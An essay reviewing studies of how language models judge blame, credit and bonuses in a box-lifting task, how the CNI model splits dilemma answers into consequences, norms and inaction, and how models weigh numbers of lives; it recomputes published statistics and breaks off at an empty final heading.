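In the path model, blame for an accident depends partly on whether the person could have prevented it. In most stories that is a matter of opinion, but a task about lifting boxes turns it into arithmetic. On BoxLifters, a fictional game show, two contestants try to lift a box together. Each has a strength between 1 and 10, which is the most force they can exert, and an effort, which is the share of that strength they actually use. So

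force = strength × effort

and the box goes up if the two forces add up to at least its weight. An observer sees all these numbers and rates, from 0 to 10, how much blame each contestant deserves for a failure or how much credit for a success.

The scenarios leave out the contestants' motives, which makes it easier to see what else affects blame. People do consider motives when they can infer them. In three experiments, Sarah Wu found that a model combining inferred intentions with causal attributions best captured people's responsibility judgments.

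### Seven ways to divide the blame

In 2025, *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, by Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, tested three OpenAI models on this task and compared their answers with those of people and of seven cognitive models from earlier research on people. Each cognitive model gives a contestant a score, and blame or credit should be proportional to it.

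| Cognitive model | Blame after a failure | Credit after a success |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 10 − force | force |
| Strength | strength | strength |
| Effort | 1 − effort | effort |
| Focal-agent counterfactual | P | P |
| Non-focal-agent counterfactual | 1 − partner's P | 1 − partner's P |
| Both-agent counterfactual | average of the two rows above | average of the two rows above |
| Ensemble | average of effort and both-agent | average of effort and both-agent |

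P measures counterfactual effort, meaning whether a contestant could have changed the outcome by trying harder or less hard. After a failure, P is the share of effort levels above the actual one, up to 100%, at which the pair would have lifted the box. After a success, it is the share of levels below the actual one at which the pair would have failed. Effort varies in steps of one percentage point, and the partner's force stays as it was.

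Apart from small differences due to the steps, this comes to

after a failure: P = 1 − (missing force) / (strength − force)

after a success: P = 1 − (spare force) / force

with P set to zero if the result is negative. "Missing" and "spare" refer to the pair's total compared with the weight of the box.

The paper illustrates the task with a box of weight 5 and two contestants of strength 5. Contestant A exerts 20% effort and produces a force of 1, B exerts 60% effort and produces a force of 3, and they fail to lift the box. The force model gives A a blame score of 10 − 1 = 9 and B a score of 10 − 3 = 7.

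The ensemble calculation uses P, the share of a contestant's higher effort levels that would have saved the lift. Contestant A could have saved it with any effort from 40% up, which is 61 of the 80 higher levels, so A's P is about 0.76. B would have needed at least 80%, which is 21 of the 40 higher levels, so B's P is about 0.53. Averaging each contestant's own P with one minus the partner's gives both-agent scores of about 0.62 for A and 0.38 for B. The effort model gives 0.8 and 0.4. Averaging the two models' scores gives ensemble scores of about 0.71 for A and 0.39 for B.

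Both models predict more blame for A, so this item hardly distinguishes them. An item in which both contestants produce the same force works better. Suppose the box weighs 7, A has strength 10 and tries at 20%, and B has strength 4 and tries at 50%. Each produces a force of 2, so the force model assigns each a blame of 8. But A could have made the lift succeed by trying at 50% or more, while B could not, since B's full effort would have raised the total force only to 6. The ensemble scores are 0.81 for A and 0.34 for B.

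The models' predictions also differ when both contestants try equally hard. If their strengths are 8 and 4, each exerts 50% effort, and the box is the same, the force model assigns more blame to the weaker contestant (8, versus 6 for the stronger) because the weaker one produced less force. The ensemble model assigns slightly more blame to the stronger contestant (0.56, versus 0.44 for the weaker) because the stronger one had more unused strength.

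### People count effort, GPT-4 counts force

Before the research on language models, *Actual and counterfactual effort contribute to responsibility attributions in collaborative tasks* (Xiang, Landy and colleagues, 2023) reported four experiments with 717 people. A model that used both actual and counterfactual effort best described how they judged responsibility. The finding held in a separate set of answers from 99 people.

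The study of language models used 55 combinations of strengths, efforts and box weight, in each of which the contestants matched on strength, effort or force. The prompt stated the numbers in words and asked about one contestant at a time, with the contestants in both orders. Xiang and colleagues averaged the whole numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability the language model gave each one, instead of sampling answers. A model that gave "5" a probability of 40% and "10" a probability of 60% would get a score of 8.

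When the contestants produced equal force, people gave more blame to the strong one who held back and more credit to the weak one who tried hard, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave both about the same blame and credit. When the contestants made equal effort, people treated them alike, but all three language models gave more credit to the stronger contestant and more blame to the weaker one. GPT-4 and GPT-4o agreed with people only when the contestants had equal strength, because then the one who tried harder also produced more force. In that condition, GPT-4o-mini gave credit as people did but split the blame evenly.

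The correlations with people's ratings would have hidden much of this. GPT-4's correlation was 0.90 for credit and 0.46 for blame, GPT-4o-mini's was 0.89 and −0.11, and GPT-4o's was 0.79 and 0.20. A researcher who had asked only about successes could have concluded that GPT-4 assigns credit as people do, even though it gave equal credit to contestants matched on force and people did not.

Of the seven cognitive models, the force model described GPT-4 best, with correlations of 0.82 for credit and 0.71 for blame. The ensemble described people best, at 0.90 and 0.92. GPT-4's blame correlated at 0.34 with the ensemble and only 0.10 with the both-agent counterfactual model, so whether a contestant could have changed the result seems to have hardly affected how much GPT-4 blamed them. GPT-4o-mini tended to blame contestants less when they could easily have changed the result (a correlation of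 −0.54).

### Bonuses

Xiang, Landy and colleagues (2025), in *People reward others based on their willingness to exert effort*, asked 360 people to hand out bonuses in the same task. The bonuses depended only on the contestants' actual effort, and what they could have done no longer mattered. In two further experiments with 358 people, some contestants were told how much effort to exert. People still rewarded effort, but the exact level made more difference when the contestants had chosen it themselves. The paper suggests that responsibility judgments may reflect an inference about what caused the outcome, while a bonus may motivate contestants to keep trying.

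The language models also set bonuses from 0 to 10 after being told that no contestant had known about the bonus in advance. Both people and language models gave less after a failure. The effort model's predictions correlated with people's bonuses at 0.98 after failures and 0.97 after successes. The force model again fit all three language models best, with correlations for GPT-4 of 0.81 after failures and 0.95 after successes. The language models therefore used output to judge both responsibility and reward, while people used different measures for the two.

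Paying for output can be reasonable. Sales commissions work that way, and Xiang and colleagues cite research in which children give more to the partner who produced more. One possible reason they give for the difference between language models and people is that the models have a limited ability to reason about what might have happened. That might explain the blame ratings, but it wouldn't explain the bonuses. The prompt gave effort as a percentage, so the models could have set bonuses by effort without imagining what might have happened.

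The paper's other explanations fit the bonuses better. People may value effort because it shows a willingness to cooperate, and because people who try hard are likely to improve. A language model trained on internet text might not learn this preference if that text emphasizes results. Xiang and colleagues propose telling the language model that the contestants will work together again, which would give effort an obvious practical value.

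### Ten language models

*Actual or counterfactual?* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on blame and credit, extended the comparison to ten language models from three companies. The results for the three models from the first paper are unchanged, so the new evidence comes from the other seven. The table shows how closely each language model's answers correlated with the force model and with the ensemble.

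| | Blame: force | Blame: ensemble | Credit: force | Credit: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −0.38 | −0.33 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.35 | −0.13 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.32 | −0.29 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
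| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.78 | −0.49 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The Force model fits blame judgments clearly better than the ensemble for seven of the ten language models. For credit, the two cognitive models fit about equally well for most language models, and the ensemble sometimes fits slightly better. Xiang and colleagues suggest that language models may be better at imagining how a success could have failed than how a failure could have succeeded. They note a possible parallel with earlier work, which found that language models learn more efficiently from better-than-expected results than from worse-than-expected ones.

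A simpler explanation for part of the difference is the task itself. Strength doesn't appear in the formula for successes, because halving someone's effort halves their force whether they are strong or weak. P therefore depends only on the two forces and the weight of the box. Whoever produced more force has at least as high a P, so the both-agent model never ranks the two contestants in the opposite order from the force model. After a failure, P depends on unused strength, and the two models' predictions can differ completely. The successes therefore can't separate output from counterfactual effort very well, however a language model reasons. Only the effort half of the ensemble can do that, mainly in the items with equal force or equal effort.

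Bigger models' blame ratings matched people's more closely. In the Llama 3.1 family, whose sizes are public (OpenAI's are not), the force model's lead over the ensemble on blame shrinks from 0.61 at 8 billion parameters to 0.48 at 70 billion and 0.24 at 405 billion. For Qwen2.5 72B the force model has no lead, although neither cognitive model describes its blame ratings well. Xiang and colleagues call the preference for force persistent, which is fair for the models they tested, but it is unclear from the Llama results whether it would hold in much more capable ones.

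### Could the models be repeating a number?

Qwen2.5 7B's results are the strangest in the table because it gave contestants who contributed more force both more credit (0.85) and more blame (−0.78, where the negative sign means that blame rose with force). The force model predicts only the increase in credit. A program that answered every question by repeating the contestant's force would show the same pattern, with correlations of exactly 1 and −1. GPT-3.5 shows a weaker version of this pattern.

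The prompt makes it easy to rely on force, because it states each contestant's force on the same 0-to-10 scale as the answer, while effort appears as a percentage. The better language models can't simply be copying the force figure, since they gave less blame to contestants who produced more force, but they might still favor force because it is the most convenient number. Convenience is at most part of the explanation, because strength has nearly the same scale and the models didn't follow it. People also saw the force figures and didn't favor them in this way, so the comparison is fair as a description of behavior. A new version of the prompt could leave out force, or give effort as a score out of ten, to test whether the language models' preference persists.

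Neither paper estimated any parameters. The ensemble gives its two halves equal weight because earlier research found similar weights in people. Because the cognitive models weren't fitted to the answers, they couldn't overfit them, but the results also don't show how strongly each factor affects a given language model's ratings. A language model that relied mostly on force and a little on effort would probably be classed as a force judge, as would one that ignored effort entirely. A regression of the ratings on force, effort and P would distinguish the two, and the matched pairs keep these quantities from always rising and falling together.

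All ten language models also gave their number without reasoning first, so they could not write out the several steps of arithmetic needed to work out whether A could have saved the lift. Current models could easily do the calculation, but no published study appears to have repeated the task with them, so it is unclear whether they would treat the result as relevant to blame.

### Later evidence from other tasks

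In the closest later study, *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026), language models judged teams they belonged to. Pairs of agents foraged for rewards along a line of nine locations, where bigger rewards came with a higher risk of capture by a predator. All the agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B, which is also in the table above, and most had instructions that made them more or less willing to take risks. Each pair foraged at the midpoint of their two choices and shared the result. Each agent then divided the credit for a harvest, or the blame for a capture, between itself and its partner on a scale from 0 to 1. The study compared 800 agents with 764 people who had played the same game.

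Both people and agents took more responsibility when they had made the riskier choice. For people, each extra step of risk compared with the partner added 0.042 to their own share of the credit and 0.066 to their share of the blame. For agents, it added 0.049 to credit and 0.036 to blame. The difference in risk therefore affected people's judgments more after a failure and agents' judgments more after a success. Okada and colleagues connect this to the box-lifting results, and in both tasks people and language models do differ most clearly over failures. But players in the foraging game don't differ in strength or effort, so we can't tell from it whether the agents judged by output or by effort.

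Control is the feature closest to counterfactual effort in the benchmark from Yu and colleagues, and it had the least reliable influence on judgments. Across 23 open models, larger models agreed more with the benchmark's experts, although the models also differed in training.

The best evidence on step-by-step reasoning comes from medicine. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked people and 12 language models about two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom drank heavily, used drugs, smoked or ate badly. They tested seven of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. On a five-point scale, people rated this patient's responsibility for the behavior at 4.42 on average, and the language models rated it at 4.43. For the illness and for being denied the kidney, the models that reasoned gave ratings close to people's, while those that didn't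 assigned less responsibility.

Reasoning did not have the same effect on decisions about who should get the kidney. Most people gave it to the patient without the harmful habit, whereas the language models usually chose at random, and reasoning either made them more likely to do so or had no effect. If box-lifting works the same way, letting a current model reason could bring its blame ratings closer to people's without changing how it hands out bonuses. However, Hosseini and colleagues report averages over many models, and a patient's drinking differs from a contestant's effort because a language model could be applying medical ethics' long-standing principle of equal treatment, which has no equivalent for box-lifting.

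## Can a dilemma answer be split into consequences, norms and a preference for inaction?

A language model that lets chance decide who gets a kidney may be following a rule of equal treatment, or it may be avoiding the choice. The best-known dilemmas in moral psychology raise the same difficulty. In the footbridge case, pushing a man off a bridge would kill him but stop a trolley that is about to kill five people. Someone who finds the push acceptable may care a lot about saving lives, care little about the rule against killing, or prefer doing something to doing nothing. We can't tell which from the answer, because the option with the better outcome also breaks the rule and requires action.

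Researchers have often called acceptance "utilitarian" and refusal "deontological" anyway. Gawronski and Ng (2024) point out in *Beyond Trolleyology* that people with strong psychopathic traits tend to accept such sacrifices more often than others, which under these labels would make them unusually devoted to the greater good. It seems more likely that they are less bothered by causing harm.

### Four versions of one story

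*Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) introduced the CNI model, which separates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). This requires answers to four versions of the same story.

In one of the stories, you run a hospital in a developing country, and a foreign student with an immune deficiency has caught a contagious virus. In two versions, the only drug that can stop the virus from spreading would kill her, so a norm forbids giving it to her. In the other two, she will die unless you send her home for treatment, so a norm prescribes sending her, although taking her out of quarantine could spread the virus. In one version of each pair, the virus is deadly to children and old people, and in the other it causes stomach cramps at worst. If it is deadly, giving the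 drug does more good than harm, while sending the student home does more harm than good. If it only causes cramps, the reverse is true.

The model treats each answer as a path through a tree with three forks. At the first fork, the person decides by the outcome with probability C, acting if the benefits of acting are larger than the costs. Otherwise the person reaches the second fork and follows the norm with probability N. A person who does neither chooses inaction with probability I, whatever the version of the dilemma. An I above 0.5 means a general preference for inaction, and an I below 0.5 means a preference for action. Adding up the probabilities of the paths that end in action gives four equations.

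| Version | Chance of action |
|---|---|
| Norm forbids action, benefits larger | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
| Norm forbids action, costs larger | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
| Norm prescribes action, benefits larger | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
| Norm prescribes action, costs larger | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |

Under either norm, the chance of action is exactly C higher when the benefits are larger. The model therefore can't describe someone who gives more weight to outcomes when a norm forbids acting than when one prescribes it. This equal difference is the only restriction the model places on the answers, apart from keeping each parameter between 0 and 1. Four observed rates and three parameters leave one degree of freedom, so a test of the model's fit mostly tests whether outcomes matter equally under both norms.

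The usual test statistic is

G² = 2 × sum of (observed count × ln(observed count / predicted count))

with the sum running over both answers to all four versions. It is zero for a perfect fit. With one degree of freedom, it exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time if the model is right.

The CNI model usually fits people's answers. Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020) list 23 of their own studies in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, and the model's predictions differed significantly from the answers in only two. In a study by other researchers, *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction?*, the fit statistic G² was 0.95, and the estimates were 0.12 for sensitivity to consequences (C), 0.25 for sensitivity to norms (N) and 0.45 for preference for inaction (I).

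The parameters also help explain the psychopathy result. In one study, people with few psychopathic traits had a C of 0.27, an N of 0.36 and an I of 0.59. For people with many such traits, the values were 0.13, 0 and 0.53. When the norm forbids acting but the benefits of acting exceed the costs, as on the footbridge, the first equation predicts that the first group will accept the action 46% of the time and the second group 54%. Judged by that version alone, the second group looks more utilitarian, even though outcomes affect its answers only about half as much.

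An older method, process dissociation, uses only the two versions in which a norm forbids action. It has a parameter U for concern with outcomes and a parameter D for the rule against causing harm:

chance of inaction when costs are larger = U + (1 − U) × D

chance of inaction when benefits are larger = (1 − U) × D

Someone who refuses every action gets a U of 0 and a D of 1, and so looks like a perfect rule follower. The two dilemma versions that the CNI model adds can distinguish this person from someone who follows rules, because a person who refuses every action would also refuse when a norm prescribes acting.

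### DeepSeek-R1 in the tree

Wu and Deng (2025), in *What Counts Underlying LLMs' Moral Dilemma Judgments?*, fitted the CNI model to three open language models: Qwen-1.5-14B, Llama3-8B and DeepSeek-R1. Developers have since replaced all three, but no other published study appears to have estimated C, N and I for a language model. Wu and Deng gave each model 48 dilemmas (12 stories in four versions each), ten times per dilemma. The model had to answer only yes or no to whether the action was acceptable, with a certainty score. The prompt said either that nobody could observe the decision or that two people could.

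For DeepSeek-R1 without observers, the estimates were C = 0, N = 0.208 and I = 0.211. Since C is zero, DeepSeek-R1 never answers based on consequences, and it follows the norm 20.8% of the time. In the other 79.2% of cases, it acts with probability 1 − 0.211 = 0.789. Where the norm forbids action, the predicted rate of action is 0.792 × 0.789 = 0.625. Where the norm prescribes action, following it also leads to action, so the predicted rate is 0.625 + 0.208 = 0.833.

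| Version | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids action, benefits larger | 0.625 | 0.667 |
| Norm forbids action, costs larger | 0.625 | 0.583 |
| Norm prescribes action, benefits larger | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| Norm prescribes action, costs larger | 0.833 | 0.917 |

The predictions are the average of each pair. In the second pair, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the action more often when the action did more harm than good. The CNI model can't represent this, because C is a probability and can't be negative. The best fit sets C to zero, which is the value a judge who ignored outcomes would also get.

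Wu and Deng report no fit statistic, but the published rates are enough to calculate one. If all 480 answers from each language model are treated as independent, G² is 14.3 for DeepSeek-R1, 6.7 for Qwen and 5.0 for Llama, and the test rejects the CNI model for all three. If the ten repeats of each dilemma are counted as one answer, the values fall to 1.4, 0.7 and 0.5, and the test no longer rejects the model for any of them.

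The second count is more accurate. Wu and Deng set the temperature to zero, the most predictable setting, so repeats should almost always be identical. Of the 24 acceptance rates they report for models deciding alone, 23 are multiples of 1/12, as expected if a model gave the same answer all ten times to each of the 12 dilemmas of a type. Each model therefore gave little more than 48 separate answers per condition, too few for a pass to mean much. DeepSeek-R1's strange preference for costly actions comes from two stories out of 12.

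The main conclusion, that norms influence all three models more than consequences do, is better supported for Qwen and Llama than for DeepSeek-R1. Qwen accepted none of the 24 actions that a norm forbids and 12 of the 24 that a norm prescribes. Llama accepted about 2 and 16, and DeepSeek-R1 accepted 15 and 20. The difference for DeepSeek-R1 is not statistically significant if each dilemma counts once.

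Some of the printed confidence intervals are also wrong. Qwen's N is 0.5 with an interval from 0.871 to 1.13, and its I is 1 with an interval from 0.429 to 0.571. The two intervals were probably swapped, since each is centered on the other estimate. Swapping them back would still leave an interval that reaches 1.13, and a probability can't exceed 1. The formula used to compute it evidently doesn't work for estimates at the edge of the possible range.

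The effects of being observed are estimated from equally few answers. With two observers, Qwen's N fell from 0.50 to 0.33, which corresponds to four fewer acceptances among the 24 actions that a norm prescribes. DeepSeek-R1's C rose from 0 to 0.11, with an interval that excludes zero, so its apparent insensitivity to consequences disappeared when one sentence of the prompt changed.

### How far from people?

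The reply by Gawronski and colleagues gives parameters for 16 groups of people, two in each of eight studies. The table compares the range of each parameter across these groups with Wu and Deng's estimates for language models when no observers are present.

| | C | N | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, lowest to highest group | 0.13 to 0.27 | 0.00 to 0.40 | 0.44 to 0.61 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
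| Llama3-8B | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The language models differ from people most clearly in I, but I is also the hardest parameter to interpret. In Wu and Deng's prompts, "yes" always meant action, so a model that tends to answer "no" would get a high I even without a preference for inaction. People's I also depends on the question. In two studies, it was 0.48 and 0.44 when people were asked whether the action was acceptable, but 0.61 and 0.58 when they were asked whether they would do it. I is also the least stable of the three parameters in people. Gawronski and Ng report a correlation of 0.41 between measurements a month apart, compared with 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N. Asking a language model in half of the prompts whether it is acceptable *not* to act would separate a preference for inaction from a tendency to answer "no".

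The low C values may not hold for stronger models. In the experiments of Sauter and Schirmer, the answers of larger closed models often shifted more than people's when the story spelled out the consequences. In a story about banning a controversial user from a social media platform to prevent harm, this shifted people's answers moderately, while some models' preferences reversed completely. The CNI stories change the outcome in only a few words, such as "deadly to seniors and children", and don't state that the change matters. A small model might fail to detect the change, or detect it and give it no weight, and C would be zero in both cases.

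### What do the three numbers measure?

Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, object to the CNI model's basic division. They argue that a preference for inaction is often itself a moral norm, known to doctors as "first, do no harm". They also point out that the norms forbidding action in the stories differ in strength from the norms prescribing it. In one story, a norm forbids a surgeon to kill a patient for his organs, and in the reversed version a norm prescribes stopping another surgeon from doing so. Most people consider the first duty much stricter. Stopping a colleague also has other consequences, such as retaliation or damage to the hospital's lines of authority.

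Gawronski and colleagues agree that a preference for inaction can be deontological. They reply that C, N and I describe patterns in the answers, whatever thoughts or feelings produce them, and that a difference in the strength of the norms will show up in N and I. This reasonably defends the arithmetic, but it makes the parameters' names less informative. For example, Qwen's N of 0.5 and I of 1 could describe a judge who follows norms half the time and otherwise prefers inaction. Exactly the same answers could come from a judge who never breaks a prohibition, treats a duty to help as binding half the time, and has no view about inaction as such.

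Baron and Goodwin's other main objection is that people may disagree with the researchers about what the norm is or which outcome is worse. In data from one of the original studies, 29% of answers favored acting when norm and outcome both opposed it, and 32% opposed acting when both favored it. In the CNI model, these answers reflect a general preference for action or inaction. To test whether disagreement could explain them, Baron and Goodwin asked 100 people for their own view of the norm and the outcome in each case. For the virus story, 26% and 40% of answers went against both norm and outcome as the researchers classified them, but only 7% and 9% went against both as the participants saw them. Some participants added options of their own, such as quarantining the student.

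This is strong evidence that people read the stories differently from the people who wrote them, although Baron and Goodwin acknowledge that some participants may have adjusted their view of the norm to match the answer they had just given. Gawronski and colleagues consider the method circular. They argue that if an answer counts as following a norm only when the person consciously identifies that norm, conscious thoughts about norms can no longer explain the answer. They prefer to check whether changing the norm or the outcome changes people's answers to each story.

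By that standard, one of Gawronski and colleagues' own six stories failed. In it, guerrillas threaten to behead a journalist unless a government pays a ransom, and the intended norm prescribes paying. In six of eight studies, the norm did not affect people's answers, and in the other two it had the opposite of the intended effect. Many people presumably think there is a norm against paying ransoms. Gawronski and colleagues recommend leaving the story out, and when they reanalyzed the eight studies without it, 23 of 24 comparisons between groups gave the same result. Wu and Deng print this story as their example, so at least one of their 12 stories was already known to be unsuitable.

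Answers that go against both norm and outcome are even more common in some language models. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the action 58% of the time when both opposed it, and Qwen refused 58% of the time when both favored acting. In the CNI model, these answers count as a strong preference for action in DeepSeek-R1 and for inaction in Qwen, but the language models may also have understood the stories differently. A researcher could check by asking each model, in separate conversations, which option has the better outcome and whether a moral rule favors one of them.

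Baron and Goodwin responded to the reply in a second article, also titled *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, and returned to the problem of ambiguity. They suggest that a trait such as psychopathy may affect how people interpret an unclear story rather than how much they care about norms or consequences. Two language models could also give different answers because they interpret the story differently.

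### The order of the forks

In the CNI model, the first fork is whether the outcome decides the answer, and the second is whether the norm does. Gawronski and colleagues concede that this order is arbitrary, because any order of the three forks fits a set of answers equally well. They show that 21 of 24 comparisons between groups come out the same if the norm goes first, and that all the differences keep their direction. But the order can change whether C or N is larger within one group. For the people with few psychopathic traits, C is 0.27 and N is 0.36 when the outcome goes first, and the two values swap when the norm goes first. Changing the outcome and changing the norm had almost the same effect on this group's answers, about 27 percentage points each. The second parameter comes out larger because it applies only to the answers that the first fork has left undecided.

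Wu and Deng compare C with N when they conclude that the models respond to norms more than to consequences. The order of the two parameters matters little here. Putting N first raises Llama's C from 0.05 to about 0.12, still far below its N, and a C of zero stays zero. For a language model that responded to both norms and consequences, the differences between the acceptance rates would be a better guide than the parameters.

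### When the outcome and the norm disagree

In the CNI model, a person on whom both the outcome and the norm have a hold never feels torn, because the outcome wins automatically. *Norm conflicts and morality*, by Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), replaces this rule with what they call the Conflict model. It lets people skip a dilemma they can't decide. When the outcome and the norm favor different answers, the person may notice the conflict and then either skip the dilemma or settle it. The chance of settling it in favor of the outcome is

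C / (C + N)

If C is 0.2 and N is 0.3, for example, the person would follow the outcome in 40% of the conflicts they settle. When the outcome and the norm agree, there is no conflict to notice.

The skipped answers also make it possible to estimate a separate C for each of the four versions and a separate N for each kind of norm. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer found in earlier work that separate values describe people's answers better, even allowing for the extra parameters. This counts against the CNI model's only testable restriction, that C and N stay the same across versions. C is likely to differ between versions because some stories weigh a life against several other lives and others weigh it against mild discomfort. A person who cares about outcomes should find the second comparison much easier.

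Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer also rewrote the stories to meet some of Baron and Goodwin's objections. The trade-off is now always five people against one. Where the norm prescribes stepping in, the harmful plan comes from an assistant who thought the participant wanted it, so canceling it doesn't mean defying a colleague or superior. When they compared answer formats, they found evidence in favor of letting people skip a dilemma. They also found that people felt conflict more in some versions than in others, which the CNI model doesn't allow for.

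These stories would suit language models well, because a model that hedges or declines to answer could skip the dilemma. Researchers would not have to force it to say yes or no, or discard its answer. The Conflict model could also explain why DeepSeek-R1 was more willing to take an action prescribed by a norm when acting would do more harm than good than when it would do more good than harm. In the first case, the outcome and the norm disagree, and if C is close to zero, the language model follows the norm and acts in nearly every conflict it notices and settles. In the second case, there is no conflict to settle, so action could be less common. This explanation can't be tested with Wu and Deng's data, because the language models had no option to skip.

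### Do groups of language models become more utilitarian?

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) also used the CNI stories, but without estimating the parameters. Six language models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and the reasoning model QwQ, rated how acceptable the act in each dilemma was on a scale from 1 to 7. Each model answered alone, then in groups of two or three copies that discussed the case for up to six rounds. On dilemmas about directly harming one person to help others, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high in groups as alone. People also become more willing to accept such harm in groups.

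Keshmirian and colleagues compared ratings from single models and groups of models on several questionnaires, including the four versions of the CNI stories. Across all six models together, groups gave significantly higher ratings than single models only where norm and outcome both favored acting (p = 0.045). They interpret this as greater sensitivity to consequences, with no change in sensitivity to norms or in the preference for inaction. They cite a CNI study of human groups that attributed the shift in people's judgments to sensitivity to consequences alone.

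The CNI equations don't support that interpretation. In the version where norm and outcome both favor acting, the chance of action can also be written as

1 − (1 − C) × (1 − N) × I

so it rises if C goes up, if N goes up or if I goes down. A higher C should also make groups less willing to act in the versions where the costs are larger, and the pooled ratings showed no significant change there.

The GPT-4.1 result is ambiguous in the same way as the footbridge case. Groups of GPT-4.1 models gave higher ratings than single models only where the action broke a norm but did more good than harm (p = 0.049). Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1 generally follows moral rules but is more willing to override them in groups when the gain is high. More concern for outcomes, less concern for norms and a weaker preference for inaction would each raise that rating. To distinguish these explanations,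 a researcher could count ratings above the midpoint as acceptance and fit C, N and I to all four versions at once, separately for single models and for groups.

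## How do language models' choices change with the number of lives?

In the CNI stories, the benefits of acting are either larger or smaller than the harms. The C parameter therefore measures whether outcomes affect a judgment. It doesn't measure scope sensitivity, which is how much a judgment changes with the number of people at stake, for example when a hundred lives are at stake instead of five.

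Research on this topic often merges three questions: whether more lives count for more, how their value grows with their number, and whether lives of different groups count equally. The answers can vary independently. For example, a judge might always save a hundred people over ten and still favor one nationality when the numbers are equal.

### Four ways to count

Let v(n) be the value of saving n lives. In the simplest case, v(n) = n, so a hundred lives count a hundred times as much as one. Under diminishing value, v(n) = n^a with a between 0 and 1, so if a is 0.5, a hundred lives count ten times as much as one. Under logarithmic value, v(n) = ln(n). Each doubling then adds the same amount, so going from one life to two matters as much as going from 500 to 1,000.

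The fourth possibility is a rule against killing that holds until the number of lives at stake crosses a threshold. Philosophers call this threshold deontology. Larry Alexander objected that the cutoff is arbitrary, since one more person in danger would turn a forbidden killing into a permitted one.

Suppose killing one person would save n others, and the log odds of approval are a constant plus a weight times v(n). Each curve in the table has a constant and weight that give 27% approval at n = 5 and 73% at n = 500. The threshold judge switches from 27% to 73% at 100 lives.

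| | n = 5 | n = 50 | n = 500 | n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 27% | 31% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| Square root (a = 0.5) | 27% | 37% | 73% | 99.7% |
| Logarithmic | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Threshold at 100 | 27% | 27% | 73% | 73% |

With only two levels, such as 5 and 500 lives, all four curves fit perfectly. A third level separates the linear curve from the logarithmic one. But if a is unknown, the power curve has three parameters and can pass through almost any three rising percentages, so testing it takes at least four levels. Locating a threshold takes even more levels, because the answers show only which two neighboring levels it lies between. Each judge also needs a separate curve, because averaging people with different thresholds produces a smooth rise.

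Choices between two groups also help tell the functions apart. A linear judge responds to the difference in the groups' sizes, and a logarithmic judge to their ratio. If both save ten people over five 73% of the time, the linear judge will also save 105 over 100 73% of the time, but the logarithmic judge will do so only 52% of the time. For 100 against 50, the linear judge is almost certain to save the larger group, while the logarithmic judge still does so 73% of the time.

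### People count differently when they can compare

In 1993, Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups of people what they would pay to keep migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. A power function fitted to these averages has an exponent a of about 0.02. This is not a good estimate for human lives in general, because each person saw only one quantity and what people would pay also depends on what they can afford. When people see two groups side by side, as in the Moral Machine experiment, saving the larger group is one of their strongest preferences.

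Some evidence also suggests that people accept breaking a moral rule when the stakes are extreme. In *Moral dilemmas and moral rules* (2006), Nichols and Mallon described a case in which killing one man would save billions of people from a virus. Many people said that killing him broke a moral rule but was still the right thing to do overall. Comparing billions of lives with a handful can't show whether approval jumps at some number or rises gradually.

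In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) tested whether a person's trade-offs could come from any single utility function. They described wars in which killing civilians would save soldiers, varied how many soldiers each civilian death would save, and let people choose intermediate options. Many people compromised, sacrificing some civilians but not the maximum.

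The test was the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, from economics. Suppose someone picks option X when Y is also available, then picks Y when another option would leave both more soldiers and more civilians alive than X. If every life has positive value, no utility function can produce both choices. The axiom rules out every chain of choices that leads to such a contradiction. The compromisers' judgments largely satisfied it, which is good evidence that people weigh the two kinds of lives in a stable way. But judges would pass whether their utility was linear, square-root or logarithmic in the number of lives, and so would someone who refuses to sacrifice any civilians.

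Avner Seror applied a related consistency test to about forty language models in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024). At least one model from each major provider answered a set of structured ethical questions approximately as if it were maximizing a single utility function. As with people, passing the test shows that a model's answers are consistent, but it doesn't show how they depend on the number of lives.

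### Do more lives count for more?

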